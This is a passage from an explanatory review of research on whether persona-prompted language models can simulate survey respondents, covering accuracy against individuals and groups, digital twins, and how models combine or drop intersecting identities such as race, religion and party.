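OpinionGPT was better at reproducing answers to single questions but worse at reproducing how opinions relate to one another. Neither method came close to the real pattern of these relationships, so a good match on each question is weak evidence that a simulated group has a realistic set of views.

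Like Robinson's correlations between states, these are correlations between group averages, so they don't show which opinions individuals hold together. They are also based on only ten groups, some of which overlap. Bang and colleagues measured correlations across individuals. The two findings are compatible because a model can overstate how strongly individuals' opinions are correlated and still get wrong which positions tend to go together across groups.

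### When a group label improves a simulation

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model answers more accurately without a group label by using the same prompts with and without a persona. Each persona contained up to eight facts about a real American respondent to the World Values Survey, including age, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. Across 31 questions and more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs, the personas did not clearly improve accuracy overall and often reduced it significantly.

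Results on most questions changed little. The damage was concentrated in a few questions and in underrepresented groups, so an overall average would largely hide it. The two models, Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 4B, are small, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result may not apply to current large models.

Hu and colleagues asked a related question: whether models represent a specific group as well as they represent the general population. They chose questions from five large surveys on which groups differed strongly. All five leading models scored lower for specific groups, by 1.3 to 4.6 points on average. The loss varied by attribute:

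| Attribute in the prompt | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

These losses are probably larger than those on an ordinary survey because of how the researchers chose the questions. They also complicate GPT-4o mini's apparently good result for religion. Its shifts for religious groups were close to the right size on average, but these groups were among the hardest for the models in this benchmark to represent accurately.

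*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) proposes that personas are more useful on questions that divide people, because the model then needs information about respondents to predict who will answer differently. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, the model's default reply is probably right, and a persona can only push the model away from it. The paper's test uses six models and general social surveys from the United States and Germany. It also compares ways of choosing attributes for each question, since income may help predict worries about bills but be irrelevant to another topic.

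In earlier labelling tasks, by contrast, persona prompts reproduced people's labels better when the people agreed. The two claims may concern different outcomes, since a persona can be most accurate on questions where people agree and still add the most information where they don't. Separating accuracy from added information requires comparing the persona's answers with the same model's answers without a persona, as Taday Morocho and colleagues did.

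## Tests against the same individuals

Comparing a simulation with a group's totals can't show how often it is right about particular members. Suppose 80 of 100 people support a policy, and a model predicts support for 80 of them. If the 20 predicted opponents are the 20 real ones, every prediction is correct. If all 20 are really supporters, 40 predictions are wrong, because the model also predicted support from the 20 real opponents. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) adds that matching totals also don't show whether relationships within subgroups are right.

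A person-by-person test compares each prediction with that person's actual answer. People aren't fully consistent, so the best tests also ask them the same questions twice. How often a person's two answers match is a useful benchmark for a model's accuracy, but a model can exceed it. For example, someone who says yes 80% of the time gives the same answer twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always predicts yes for this person is right 80% of the time.

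### From a group label to a two-hour interview

The most detailed test so far comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They collected their data in 2024, but the current version (2026) uses Claude Opus 5.5. In the study, 1,052 American adults each spent about two hours telling an AI voice interviewer about their lives and their views on society. They then answered the core questions of the GSS and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

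The researchers built five simulations of each participant, each based on a different source: demographic attributes, a paragraph the person had written about themselves, survey answers, the interview transcript, or the survey and interview together. The prompts left out the person's answers to the questions being predicted. The researchers also fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5 27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions. The table shows how often each method matched participants' actual answers to 150 GSS questions.

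| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Opus 5.5 with a self-written persona | 59.7% |
| Opus 5.5 with demographics | 60.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with interview and survey | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen with demographics | 62.2% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen with interview and survey | 75.2% |
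| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

With demographics, Opus 5.5 scored only 1.1 points higher than a method that predicts the most common answer for everyone. The comparison slightly disadvantages the model, because finding the most common answer requires the sample's own data, which Opus 5.5 didn't have. But the fine-tuned model was trained on other participants' answers to each question, and it still reached only 62.2% with demographics alone. This suggests that the main obstacle is how little demographics reveal about a person's answers, rather than gaps in what the model has learned about the groups.

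The demographic simulations' personality scores look more accurate by correlation than by average error. They had a correlation of 0.73 with people's own scores, but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone. Simulations given both the interview and the survey had an average error of 0.47, compared with 0.30 when people retook the questionnaire.

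### Eight distortions

Park and colleagues also checked the simulated sample for eight distortions known from earlier research. For each one, they calculated how much of the gap between the demographic simulations and real people disappeared when the model had the interview and survey:

gap closed = (demographic value − interview and survey value) / (demographic value − human value).

| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | People | Gap closed |
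|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between distributions, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Average correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Variance along one dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% | 64% |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
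| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Excess rationality in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The distance in the third row is the average number of steps answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. The fifth row is the share of variation in all the answers that a single scale, such as left to right, could explain. The correlations are absolute values.

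The second row shows flattening, here across the whole sample. With demographics alone, the simulated answers had 70% of the real standard deviation. The fourth to sixth rows show the excess consistency between opinions that Bang and colleagues found in simulated partisans. Interviews and surveys roughly halved these errors but eliminated none of them. Across all eight measures, the median share of the gap closed was 53.5%. The median was 69.3% for the model fine-tuned on interviews and surveys, and 28% for the one fine-tuned on demographics.

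Newer models don't necessarily compress the variation less. GPT-4o, which the researchers had used in an earlier analysis, compressed it very little when given only demographics. That fits the hedging that Rennard and Xypolopoulos found in the related GPT-4o mini.

The simulations failed most clearly on economic games, in which participants decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger or contribute to a common fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone and 0.21 for people's own retest. The simulated choices were too close to the one that would earn the most money. Fine-tuning didn't solve this problem, because the fine-tuned models gave nearly everyone the same answer and contributed too much instead of too little. Park and colleagues suggest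 that an interview may reveal the values people express without showing how they act when their own money is at stake.

The failure also limits what we can conclude from the GSS result. To keep the model from looking up answers, the researchers screened 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions and removed 27 GSS questions that overlapped with the interview. Even so, the interviews stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Using what people have said about themselves is legitimate, but the gain may be smaller on subjects they have never discussed.

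The participants also weren't a random sample of Americans. A survey firm recruited them to fill quotas, and they had to be willing to talk to an AI for two hours. Only 2.3% had no high-school degree, compared with a target of 10.6%, and 35.3% were Democrats, against a target of 27%. The research team registered its main analyses in advance, but not the distortion measures or the simulations that used survey answers. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people.

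### Digital twins that resemble demographic personas

A simulation built from extensive data about one real person is often called a digital twin. It is meant to replace the group stereotype with the individual, and *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does. Each twin used one person's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. The same people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their willingness to share a news article. The main model was GPT-4.1, released in 2025.

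The accuracy score was 1 minus the average error, measured as a fraction of the scale's range. The researchers also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers for each outcome.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic attributes | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
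| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Hundreds of additional answers made no significant difference to accuracy but did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen using an example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point each time, but only the full twins show which person feels less in control.

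On average, the full twins' answers differed from the demographic personas' answers by 0.132 of the scale and from the real people's answers by 0.252. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that the twins rely too heavily on demographics. But the twins and the personas share a model and its tendencies, while real people's answers include inconsistencies that no twin could predict. The twins' answers would therefore be somewhat closer to the personas' even if the twins made good use of all the data.

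Park and colleagues ran a similar test on 200 participants and found the opposite for their best simulations, which used the interview and survey. These matched the person's answer 73% of the time and the answer of a generic simulation, which knew nothing about the person, 64% of the time. Simulations based on demographics matched the person 61% of the time and the generic simulation 75% of the time. In a separate test of stereotyping, the interview and survey simulations also agreed with the person more often than with a prediction based on age, gender, race, ideology and party, but by only 3.6 points.

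The newer model may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, although replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't improve Peng and colleagues' results overall. Another likely reason is that Park and colleagues' data more closely resembled the questions. They predicted social attitudes from other social attitudes and a life story, whereas Peng and colleagues often used personality and reasoning tests to predict reactions to new subjects, such as algorithms that select job applicants. The failure on economic games also suggests that, even with Opus 5.5, individual data help less when the task is unlike anything in them.

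### Swapping people's profiles

Making the demographic label conflict with the person's own answers tests more directly which of the two a model uses. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) did this with 1,000 respondents to a Pew survey on economic inequality and 1,513 respondents to a survey on national identity. Each prompt contained eight of a respondent's earlier answers, along with that person's own 15-item demographic profile, a randomly chosen respondent's profile, or no profile. The main results come from eleven open models.

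The researchers then grouped the predictions made with swapped profiles in two ways. The predictions reproduced 36% of the real differences between groups in the Pew survey when grouped by the profile in the prompt, but only 12% when grouped by the respondents' actual profiles. For example, people in the survey with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own shares or similar investments than people with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. In the median model, the predicted gap was 51 points when grouped by the income in the prompt and 2 points when grouped by the respondents' actual income.

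A model can reasonably rely on a profile that the prompt presents as fact, and a regression trained on correct profiles also followed the swapped ones. But the regression reproduced 27% of the differences between the respondents' actual groups, so the eight answers contained information about these people that the language models did not use.

Correct profiles improved predictions about individuals only slightly, reducing the median model's error by 3% in the Pew survey and 1% in the other. GPT-6.1 Terra, a newer commercial model, improved about twice as much as the median open model. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) compared demographics with earlier opinions on an online debate platform. According to Wang, Shan and Ku, it too found that demographics improved predictions only slightly once the model had the earlier opinions.

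In the swapping study, the median model given correct profiles produced differences between groups that were only about a fifth of their real size, and GPT-6.1 Terra's were about two thirds. This seems to contradict the evidence of exaggeration. One likely reason is that the profiles left out party and political ideology, the attributes that models most clearly exaggerate. The study also examined only differences that were clearly present among real people, so it didn't count differences that a model invented. And it used the models' probabilities for each option instead of single answers.

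Pew built twins of its own panelists and took one answer from each. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between groups and gave some answers almost unanimously. A simulation can therefore caricature groups even when it is built from detailed data about individuals.

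### How much demographics reveal about one person

Demographics can't help a model much if they barely predict people's answers, as in most of the labelling tasks that Tiancheng Hu and Nigel Collier examined in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*. Across ten sets of human judgments, the annotators' attributes explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. Some of the remaining variance comes from differences between the texts, which no information about the annotators could explain. Even without that part, the published figures imply that the attributes explained at most about 15% of the variance.

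Votes are much more predictable. The same method explained 72% of the variance in people's presidential votes in 2012, although the attributes included political attitudes and behaviour. Hu and Collier gave language models personas for 21 questions from the same election survey. The models did better on questions whose answers a regression could predict more accurately from the attributes. The best model captured about 81% of the variance that the regression could explain. The personas were of little use where the attributes explained less than 10% of the variance. These models are now several generations old, but the low figures for the labelling tasks come from human data, so a better model wouldn't change them.

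People who share a demographic profile often disagree, too. Fröhling and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hwang and colleagues in which agreement between such people was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The same study found that a person's three most relevant past opinions were as useful to a model as demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions combined.

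The subject of the question also matters. Wang, Shan and Ku separated questions about people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, from questions about their attitudes. With correct profiles, the median model reproduced 76% of the real group differences in circumstances but only 22% of those in attitudes. The regression reproduced 92% and 77%, so attitudes were harder to predict but still predictable. Some errors reversed the real pattern. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for ensuring an adequate income in retirement, but seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists would say so more often.

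## People who belong to several groups at once

Most of the profiles in these tests listed several identities, such as a person's race, gender, income and religion. The results show how accurate the answers were, but not whether the model combined the identities or relied on one and ignored the rest. Judging that requires knowing how identities combine in real people, which legal scholars and social scientists were studying long before language models existed.

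### Intersectionality in its own terms

In the 1970s, five Black women sued General Motors over its policy of laying off its newest hires first. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a later recession. A federal court rejected the claim of sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women before 1964, although those women were white. It advised the plaintiffs to join another race discrimination lawsuit against the company and refused to let them sue specifically as Black women.

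In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the article that introduced the term intersectionality, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw argued that courts treated white women's experience as the standard for sex discrimination and Black men's as the standard for race discrimination. An employer could therefore pass both tests by hiring white women for its offices and Black men for its factories, even if it hired no Black women. In another case from the article, a court refused to let a Black woman represent female employees in general because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman.

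In Crenshaw's account, a combination of identities sometimes, but not always, produces something new. Black women may be treated much as white women are, much as Black men are, as one would expect from adding racial and sex discrimination together, or in ways specific to Black women. The same possibilities exist in the earlier example of 100 people and a policy.

Later scholars disagreed about how to study this, and the sociologist Leslie McCall sorted their approaches into three in *The Complexity of Intersectionality* (2005). Anticategorical scholars question the categories themselves, because labels such as "Hispanic" impose sharp boundaries on a messier reality. Intracategorical scholars closely study one neglected combination, such as working-class Black women, and the differences among its members. Intercategorical scholars provisionally accept the usual categories and compare many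 combinations to measure inequality between them. Survey tests of language models are intercategorical, so they can't be used to answer the objection that the labels describe people badly.

The psychologist Lisa Bowleg raised a different difficulty in *When Black + Lesbian + Woman ≠ Black Lesbian Woman* (2008), drawing on her research with Black lesbians. If an interviewer asks about race, then gender, then sexuality, people will give separate answers, even though they don't experience these as separate parts of their lives. Their identities then look additive partly because of how the questions were asked. Most opinion surveys have a similar limit. Two groups can both say they worry about their bills, for example, but for different reasons that the survey doesn't record.

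People also hold stereotypes about combinations of groups. Ghavami and Peplau (2013), in *An Intersectional Analysis of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, asked 627 American undergraduates to list ten attributes that their culture associates with one of 17 groups, such as women, Black people or Black women. The lists for combined groups included attributes that were on neither the list for the ethnic group nor the list for the gender. Stereotypes of an ethnic group also generally resembled those of its men more than those of its women. A model that absorbed these stereotypes might therefore draw mainly on stereotypes of Black men when a prompt says only that a person is Black.

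### Measuring how far identities add up

Researchers who study health inequalities often use a method called MAIHDA, short for multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy. It groups people by their combination of identities, as a study of schools groups pupils by school. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the method on simulated blood sugar readings for 33,000 people in 384 combinations of sex, race, education, income and age.

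The method fits two models to the same data. The first contains only the combinations and estimates how much their averages vary. In the tutorial this variance is 9.33, and the variance among people within a combination is about 90, so the combinations explain 9.4% of the total. (This is the share explained that was used earlier to define caricature.) The second model adds one average effect for each sex, race, level of education and so on. Whatever variance remains between the combinations is interaction, and

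additive share = (variance between combinations − variance left after the additive effects) / variance between combinations.

In the tutorial, 0.80 remains, so the additive share is 91%. The readings are simulated, so this figure only illustrates the calculation, but real data often give similar results. *Socioeconomic differences in body mass index in Spain* found that additive effects explained 86% of the variation between combinations, and that interactions accounted for 1.9% of the variance in body mass index.

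MAIHDA also pulls the estimate for each combination towards its additive prediction, most strongly when the combination has few members. The fraction of the observed departure that it keeps is

V / (V + W / n),

where V is the variance left between combinations, W is the variance within them and n is the number of people. With the tutorial's figures, the method keeps about 50% of the departure for a group of 114 people and 12% for a group of 15. This prevents a few unusual people from making a whole combination look exceptional. But it also means that a small group with a real interaction may look almost additive.

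A high additive share is weaker evidence than it sounds, as a simplified version of the General Motors case shows. Suppose an employer receives equal numbers of applications from white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and hires 40% of applicants from each of the first three groups but no Black women. The hiring rate is 30% overall and 20% for both Black applicants and women, so the additive prediction for Black women is 10%, close to the true rate of zero. The additive share is 67% even though only Black women are treated differently, because their exclusion also lowers the averages for Black applicants and for women.

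Whether two identities interact also depends on the scale used. If a risk is 10% for people with neither identity and 20% for people with either one alone, adding the two 10-point increases predicts 30% for people with both, while doubling the risk for each identity predicts 40%. An actual risk of 40% is therefore an interaction on the additive scale but not on the multiplicative scale.

Researchers have disputed both MAIHDA's statistics and what its results mean for intersectionality. Lizotte, Mahendran and colleagues (2020) asked which statistical methods fit the theory, and Wilkes and Karimi (2024), in *What does the MAIHDA method explain?*, criticised the method's structure. According to Evans, Borrell and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifications on the Intersectional MAIHDA Approach*, Wilkes and Karimi argued that the combinations overlap too much with the identities that define them, and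 recommended ordinary regression with interaction terms. Evans and colleagues reply that the identities describe the combinations rather than the individuals within them, so the identities are supposed to explain the differences between combinations. They add that Lizotte's group later ran simulations and now favours MAIHDA when there are many small groups.

Accurate estimates of group averages don't settle what those averages mean. Nasir Bashir, a researcher at Cambridge's MRC Biostatistics Unit, warns that explanations unrelated to intersectionality may account for the same results equally well. The tutorial accepts a version of this point, since it separates what people are exposed to from the effect on a measured outcome. Black women might face a distinct kind of discrimination and still have an average blood sugar level equal to the additive prediction. The tutorial therefore treats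 intersectionality as a framework for asking questions and holds that missing interactions neither prove nor disprove it. That seems right, but if a missing interaction doesn't count against the theory, then the presence of an interaction doesn't do much to confirm it.

A narrower question is enough for judging simulated survey answers: does the additive prediction match what people in the combined group actually say?

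### Two identities in the prompt, one in the answer

Simulating people who belong to several groups at once is tempting because surveys can include very few of them. One Pew survey includes only about thirty Black Republicans. Rennard and Xypolopoulos used 15 Pew surveys to test whether eight language models combine identities the way real respondents do. They calculated the real distribution of answers for every pair or trio of identities with at least 20 respondents, using age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education, and had the models simulate the same groups.

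A model's answer for Black Republicans doesn't directly show which label the model used, so the researchers looked for its characteristic errors. If a model misrepresents Republicans in one way and Black people in another, it should make both errors at once when it uses both labels. The invented figures below, in percentage points, illustrate this for a question with three options.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
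|---|---|---|---|
| Error for Republicans | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Error for Black people | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| Sum of the two errors | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Error for Black Republicans | +9 | −7 | −2 |

For each pair of identities and each question, Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared the sum of the two single-identity errors with whichever single error fitted better. The last row has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the error for Republicans and 0.67 with the sum, so it counts as collapse, meaning that the model answers as if it had been given only one of the identities.

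One identity won in 75% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. But the raw percentage is hard to interpret, because the single-identity account has two chances to win and the errors for different groups often look alike. The researchers therefore created artificial pairs from GPT-4o mini's measured errors and the random differences between its repeated runs. When the artificial pairs were truly additive, one identity still won 40.3% of the time. When they were pure collapse, it won 84.3% of the time. GPT-4o mini's actual figure was 78.4%, which gives a collapse index of

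(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87,

where 0 is addition and 1 is collapse. The table gives the index with each model's own random variation as the reference, which changes GPT-4o mini's value slightly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest models in the study, answered only two of the 15 surveys.

| Model | Pairs where one identity wins | Collapse index for pairs | Trios where the sum of all three wins |
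|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.1% | 0.90 | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.8% | 0.83 | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 0.86 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.9% | 0.85 | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.4% | 0.86 | 7.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.2% | 0.90 | 8.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75.3% | 0.84 | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 0.95 | 10.0% |

A third identity added almost nothing. With three identities in the prompt, one or two of them explained the error better than the sum of all three in at least 90% of cases, so the sum was the best explanation in at most 10%. By the same kind of calibration, that share would be 67.2% for a perfectly additive model and 6.6% for a completely collapsed one.

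The researchers identified a flaw in their own test. If a model is wrong about Americans in general, that error appears in every group it simulates, so adding the errors for two groups counts the general error twice. The correct additive prediction subtracts the general error once. With this correction, the index ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, so the conclusion holds.

The calibration may also slightly favour collapse, because it builds the artificial pairs as if the measured errors for single identities were exact. Those errors include random variation, and the sum of two errors includes more of it than either one alone. Doubling the random variation reduced GPT-4o mini's index from 0.86 to 0.74, which is still much closer to collapse than to addition.

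Another of the study's results is less convincing. The researchers estimated how much weight each single-identity error receives in the combined error, and in every model the two weights added up to about 1, as if the model split the weight of one identity between two. But a model that added both identities perfectly could also produce a total near 1, because the general error is nearly as large as the combined error and should appear in it only once, however the model treats the labels.

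The collapse doesn't seem to depend on how the researchers asked. One identity dominated about as often when the model played individual people, or when the researchers took the answer from the probabilities of the options, as when the model stated a distribution. Telling the model to consider both identities made no difference for GPT-4o mini and made Claude Haiku 4.5 collapse slightly more often. When the order of the identities was reversed, the same identity still dominated in 76% of cases for Gemma and 88% for Haiku, so order alone doesn't explain the collapse.

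### Real groups are close to additive

Rennard and Xypolopoulos ran a similar test on the real survey data, using group shifts instead of errors because real people have no simulation error. In groups with at least 100 respondents, the sum of the two shifts beat the better single shift in 44.4% of cases. Sampling noise limits even a perfectly additive population to 49.3%, so real groups reached 90% of the possible score. For the same groups, GPT-4o mini scored 9.3% out of a possible 29.7%. This comparison is better evidence than the weights because it treats people and the model alike and the general error largely cancels out.

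The sizes of the shifts were close to additive as well. If we write each real combined shift as a weighted sum of its two parts, the median weight on each part is 0.95. Combined groups are also further from the population than single groups. After correction for noise, the squared distance for three identities is 2.5 times that for one, so the distance itself is about 1.6 times as large.

In the example of 100 people, 80% would have been a sensible first guess for Black women. But the evidence for that guess comes from multiple-choice questions in American surveys between 2017 and 2021, and only from combinations with at least 100 respondents. Thirty Black Republicans in a survey would be too few, yet one might most expect an interaction in an unusual combination like that. Effects that are roughly additive on average can also be far from additive on a few questions. The researchers say their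 result neither captures nor contradicts Crenshaw's account of what people experience.

### Which identity the model drops

If a model uses only one of a person's identities, it should use the one that makes more difference to real people's answers. The eight models did so in 53% to 58% of cases, compared with 50% to 52% expected by chance. They used gender much more often than its real influence warranted, and race and religion too rarely. They underused race even in the survey about racial issues. The pattern was already present before post-training in the two open models whose base versions the researchers checked.

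The figures below compare individual groups for GPT-4o mini. Each is the percentage of cases in which the model kept an identity minus the percentage in which that identity made the larger difference among real people.

| Identity | Difference, in points |
|---|---|
| Jewish | −23.0 |
| Hispanic | −22.3 |
| Atheist | −20.7 |
| Mixed-race | −19.3 |
| Black | −19.0 |
| Asian | −19.0 |
| Catholic | +3.9 |
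| Protestant | +6.4 |
| White | +16.3 |

When a prompt combines several identities, the model's answers reflect the majority identities but not the minority ones. Some of this is probably an artefact, because sampling noise in survey data makes small groups look more distinctive than they are. A Jewish identity, for example, would then seem to deserve more influence than it does. Sampling noise is a less likely explanation for Black and Hispanic respondents, who are more numerous in national surveys, so the overall pattern is more credible than the exact ranking of identities.

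Unusual combinations fared no worse than common ones. GPT-4o mini's raw error for Republican atheists was 0.277 in total variation distance, but about 0.099 of that came from the small number of real Republican atheists surveyed, and the remainder was below the average for typical combinations. Liu, Diab and Fried, however, found that models struggle to express views that are rare in a persona's group. Rennard and Xypolopoulos suggest that such findings reflect noise in small samples. That can't explain this result, because Liu, Diab and Fried checked each statement against the view in the prompt, not against a small survey group. The findings more likely conflict because describing what Republican atheists think is a different task from arguing for a position that conflicts with a label.

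Collapse currently reduces accuracy very little. The researchers used the additive rule to combine GPT-4o mini's own answers for single identities. This raised the model's average error against real people's answers slightly, from 0.238 to 0.247. When they applied the rule to real answers for single identities, the error was only 0.062. That figure is somewhat flattering because people in a combined group also belong to both single groups, but a check on separate halves of the sample supported it. The model describes single groups so inaccurately that combining its answers properly doesn't help. If future models describe single groups well, the failure to combine them will matter more.

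If someone asks a model for the views of Black Republicans and gets those of Republicans in general, inaccuracy isn't the only problem. They also haven't received what they asked for, and they can't tell that from the answer.

### When a combination is more than its parts

An audit can also make the opposite mistake and report that identities interact when they merely add up. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common test routinely makes this mistake. Under this test, a combination of identities counts as intersectional if the model treats it worse, or more differently from some reference group, than it treats either identity alone.

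Their example concerns a model that rates described people on anxiety and depression. Compared with a Hindu man, it gives a woman 3 more points of anxiety and a Muslim 4 more points of depression. If the effects simply add, a Muslim woman gets both, and her distance from the Hindu man is

√(3² + 4²) = 5.

Because 5 is greater than both 3 and 4, the test falsely indicates an interaction. An interaction would be a departure from that point, such as an extra 1.5 points that neither label predicts.

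The test can also miss real interactions. Suppose being a woman raises a rating and being Muslim lowers it. The two shifts largely cancel, so the combination may stay closer to the reference than either identity alone, even if it is some distance from what adding the shifts would predict. When two shifts are equal in size, their sum is as long as each of them if the angle between them is 120 degrees, and shorter if the angle is wider.

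To see how often this matters, Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets from language models' real answers, keeping the effect of each identity but removing every interaction between identities. Each dataset had 738 pairs of identities to test. The common test wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset, and at least one in every dataset. Their own method flagged an average of 0.09.

Most of that improvement comes from a better estimate of what chance alone would produce. Audits often shuffle the identity labels among the personas and check whether the real result is more extreme than the shuffled ones. Shuffling removes the separate effects of the identities along with any interaction, so the comparison only shows that identity matters in some way. Rahul and colleagues fit an additive regression, in which each identity has one effect, then randomly flip the signs of whatever the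 regression leaves unexplained. This preserves the separate effects and cancels the interactions. With this baseline, the common test also produced almost no false flags, but it found only 32% of the interactions the researchers had planted. Their own measure, the distance from the additive prediction, found 84%.

The figure of 0.09 applies to continuous answers, but real questionnaires use discrete scales. Suppose a model's underlying rating is 2.2 and each of two identities adds 0.2. Either identity alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3, so rounding creates an interaction. On rounded data, the new method wrongly flagged at least one pair in 20% of datasets, or in 40% if interactions created by rounding also count as errors. MAIHDA, when used to pick out individual pairs, wrongly flagged at least one in 97% of the 30 datasets the researchers ran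 it on. This is a reason to distrust its results for particular combinations, but not its estimate of how much is additive overall.

Rahul and colleagues audited 13 open models with up to 24 billion parameters. They wrote 10,000 short scenes about fictional Indian people, such as passengers waiting for a ferry, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. The models answered 82 questions about each person's personality, empathy, anxiety and depression.

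When the researchers combined the answers into nine traits, an average of 22 of the 738 pairs (3.0%) showed an interaction. When they used each question separately, the average rose to 55 pairs (7.5%). The common test flagged 52 pairs on the nine traits, but only about nine of those were among the 22.

Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation made up less than 2% of the pairs but a third of the interactions that survived. Being transgender interacted with being queer and with being heterosexual in all 13 models. The models typically rated queer transgender people as more extraverted and less anxious than the two labels would predict separately, but the difference in anxiety was only 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 21, and it weakened or disappeared in most models when the researchers reworded the prompts. The words "queer" and "transgender" overlap in meaning for many people,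 so the second label may add less information than an unrelated one would.

Pairs involving caste rarely reached significance, because each caste had few personas. The researchers therefore changed only two labels in the same scenes, from Brahmin (the top of the caste hierarchy) to Dalit (the bottom) and from rich to poor working class. In 12 of the 13 models, this produced a clearly larger interaction than a comparison pair of small changes in age and class. The models rated poor Dalits as more conscientious, and less extraverted and neurotic, than the labels' separate effects would predict. The main audit therefore missed a real interaction in the models' answers, and its 3.0% is better read as covering only the interactions it could detect.

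### Can both findings be right?

The two studies seem to contradict each other. If a model describes Black Republicans as if they were only Republicans, its answer differs from the additive prediction by exactly the shift for Black people. Rahul and colleagues would count that difference as an interaction. Since most pairs collapse in this way, their audit should have found interactions almost everywhere.

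Rahul and colleagues may have found that identities add up partly because they never used a label on its own. Every persona had six identities, so they measured each label's average effect alongside five others. Suppose that "Dalit" moves a rating by 10 points when it is the only identity in the prompt and by 1 point when there are others. Rennard and Xypolopoulos would compare the combined answer with the full 10 points and find most of the effect missing. Rahul and colleagues would estimate the effect as 1 point, find 1 point in every combination and report that the identities add up. If the model ignores an identity whenever others are present, their method would show a weak identity rather than an interaction.

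This only works if the model weakens a label by about the same amount in every combination. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that which identity a model keeps depends on the pair and the question. If "Dalit" counted for 10 points alongside some identities and nothing alongside others, its average effect would be about 5 points, and the combinations would fall about 5 points above or below the sum of the average effects. The audit in India should have detected such differences if they were large.

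The audit may have missed collapses because they were too small. Identity labels explained only 10% to 28% of the variation in answers in the five models with reported figures, so dropping one label often makes little detectable difference. The audit also uses a strict threshold, allowing at most a 5% chance of any false flag among 738 pairs. The comparison between one identity and two has no such threshold. It picks the closer match in every case, however narrow the margin, and looks for a tendency across hundreds of thousands of cases. A weak but widespread collapse could therefore dominate the results of that comparison and barely register in the audit.

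The tasks also differed. Rennard and Xypolopoulos mostly asked for the opinions of an American group identified by two or three bare labels, while Rahul and colleagues asked for a rating of one person in India described in several sentences. A model may be more likely to use every detail when the prompt describes a particular individual. Neither study varied the country, the task and the number of identities separately, so we can't tell from their results which of these matters most. The two findings are compatible, but researchers would need to test single-identity versions of the Indian personas to find out whether the models ignore labels in that task too.

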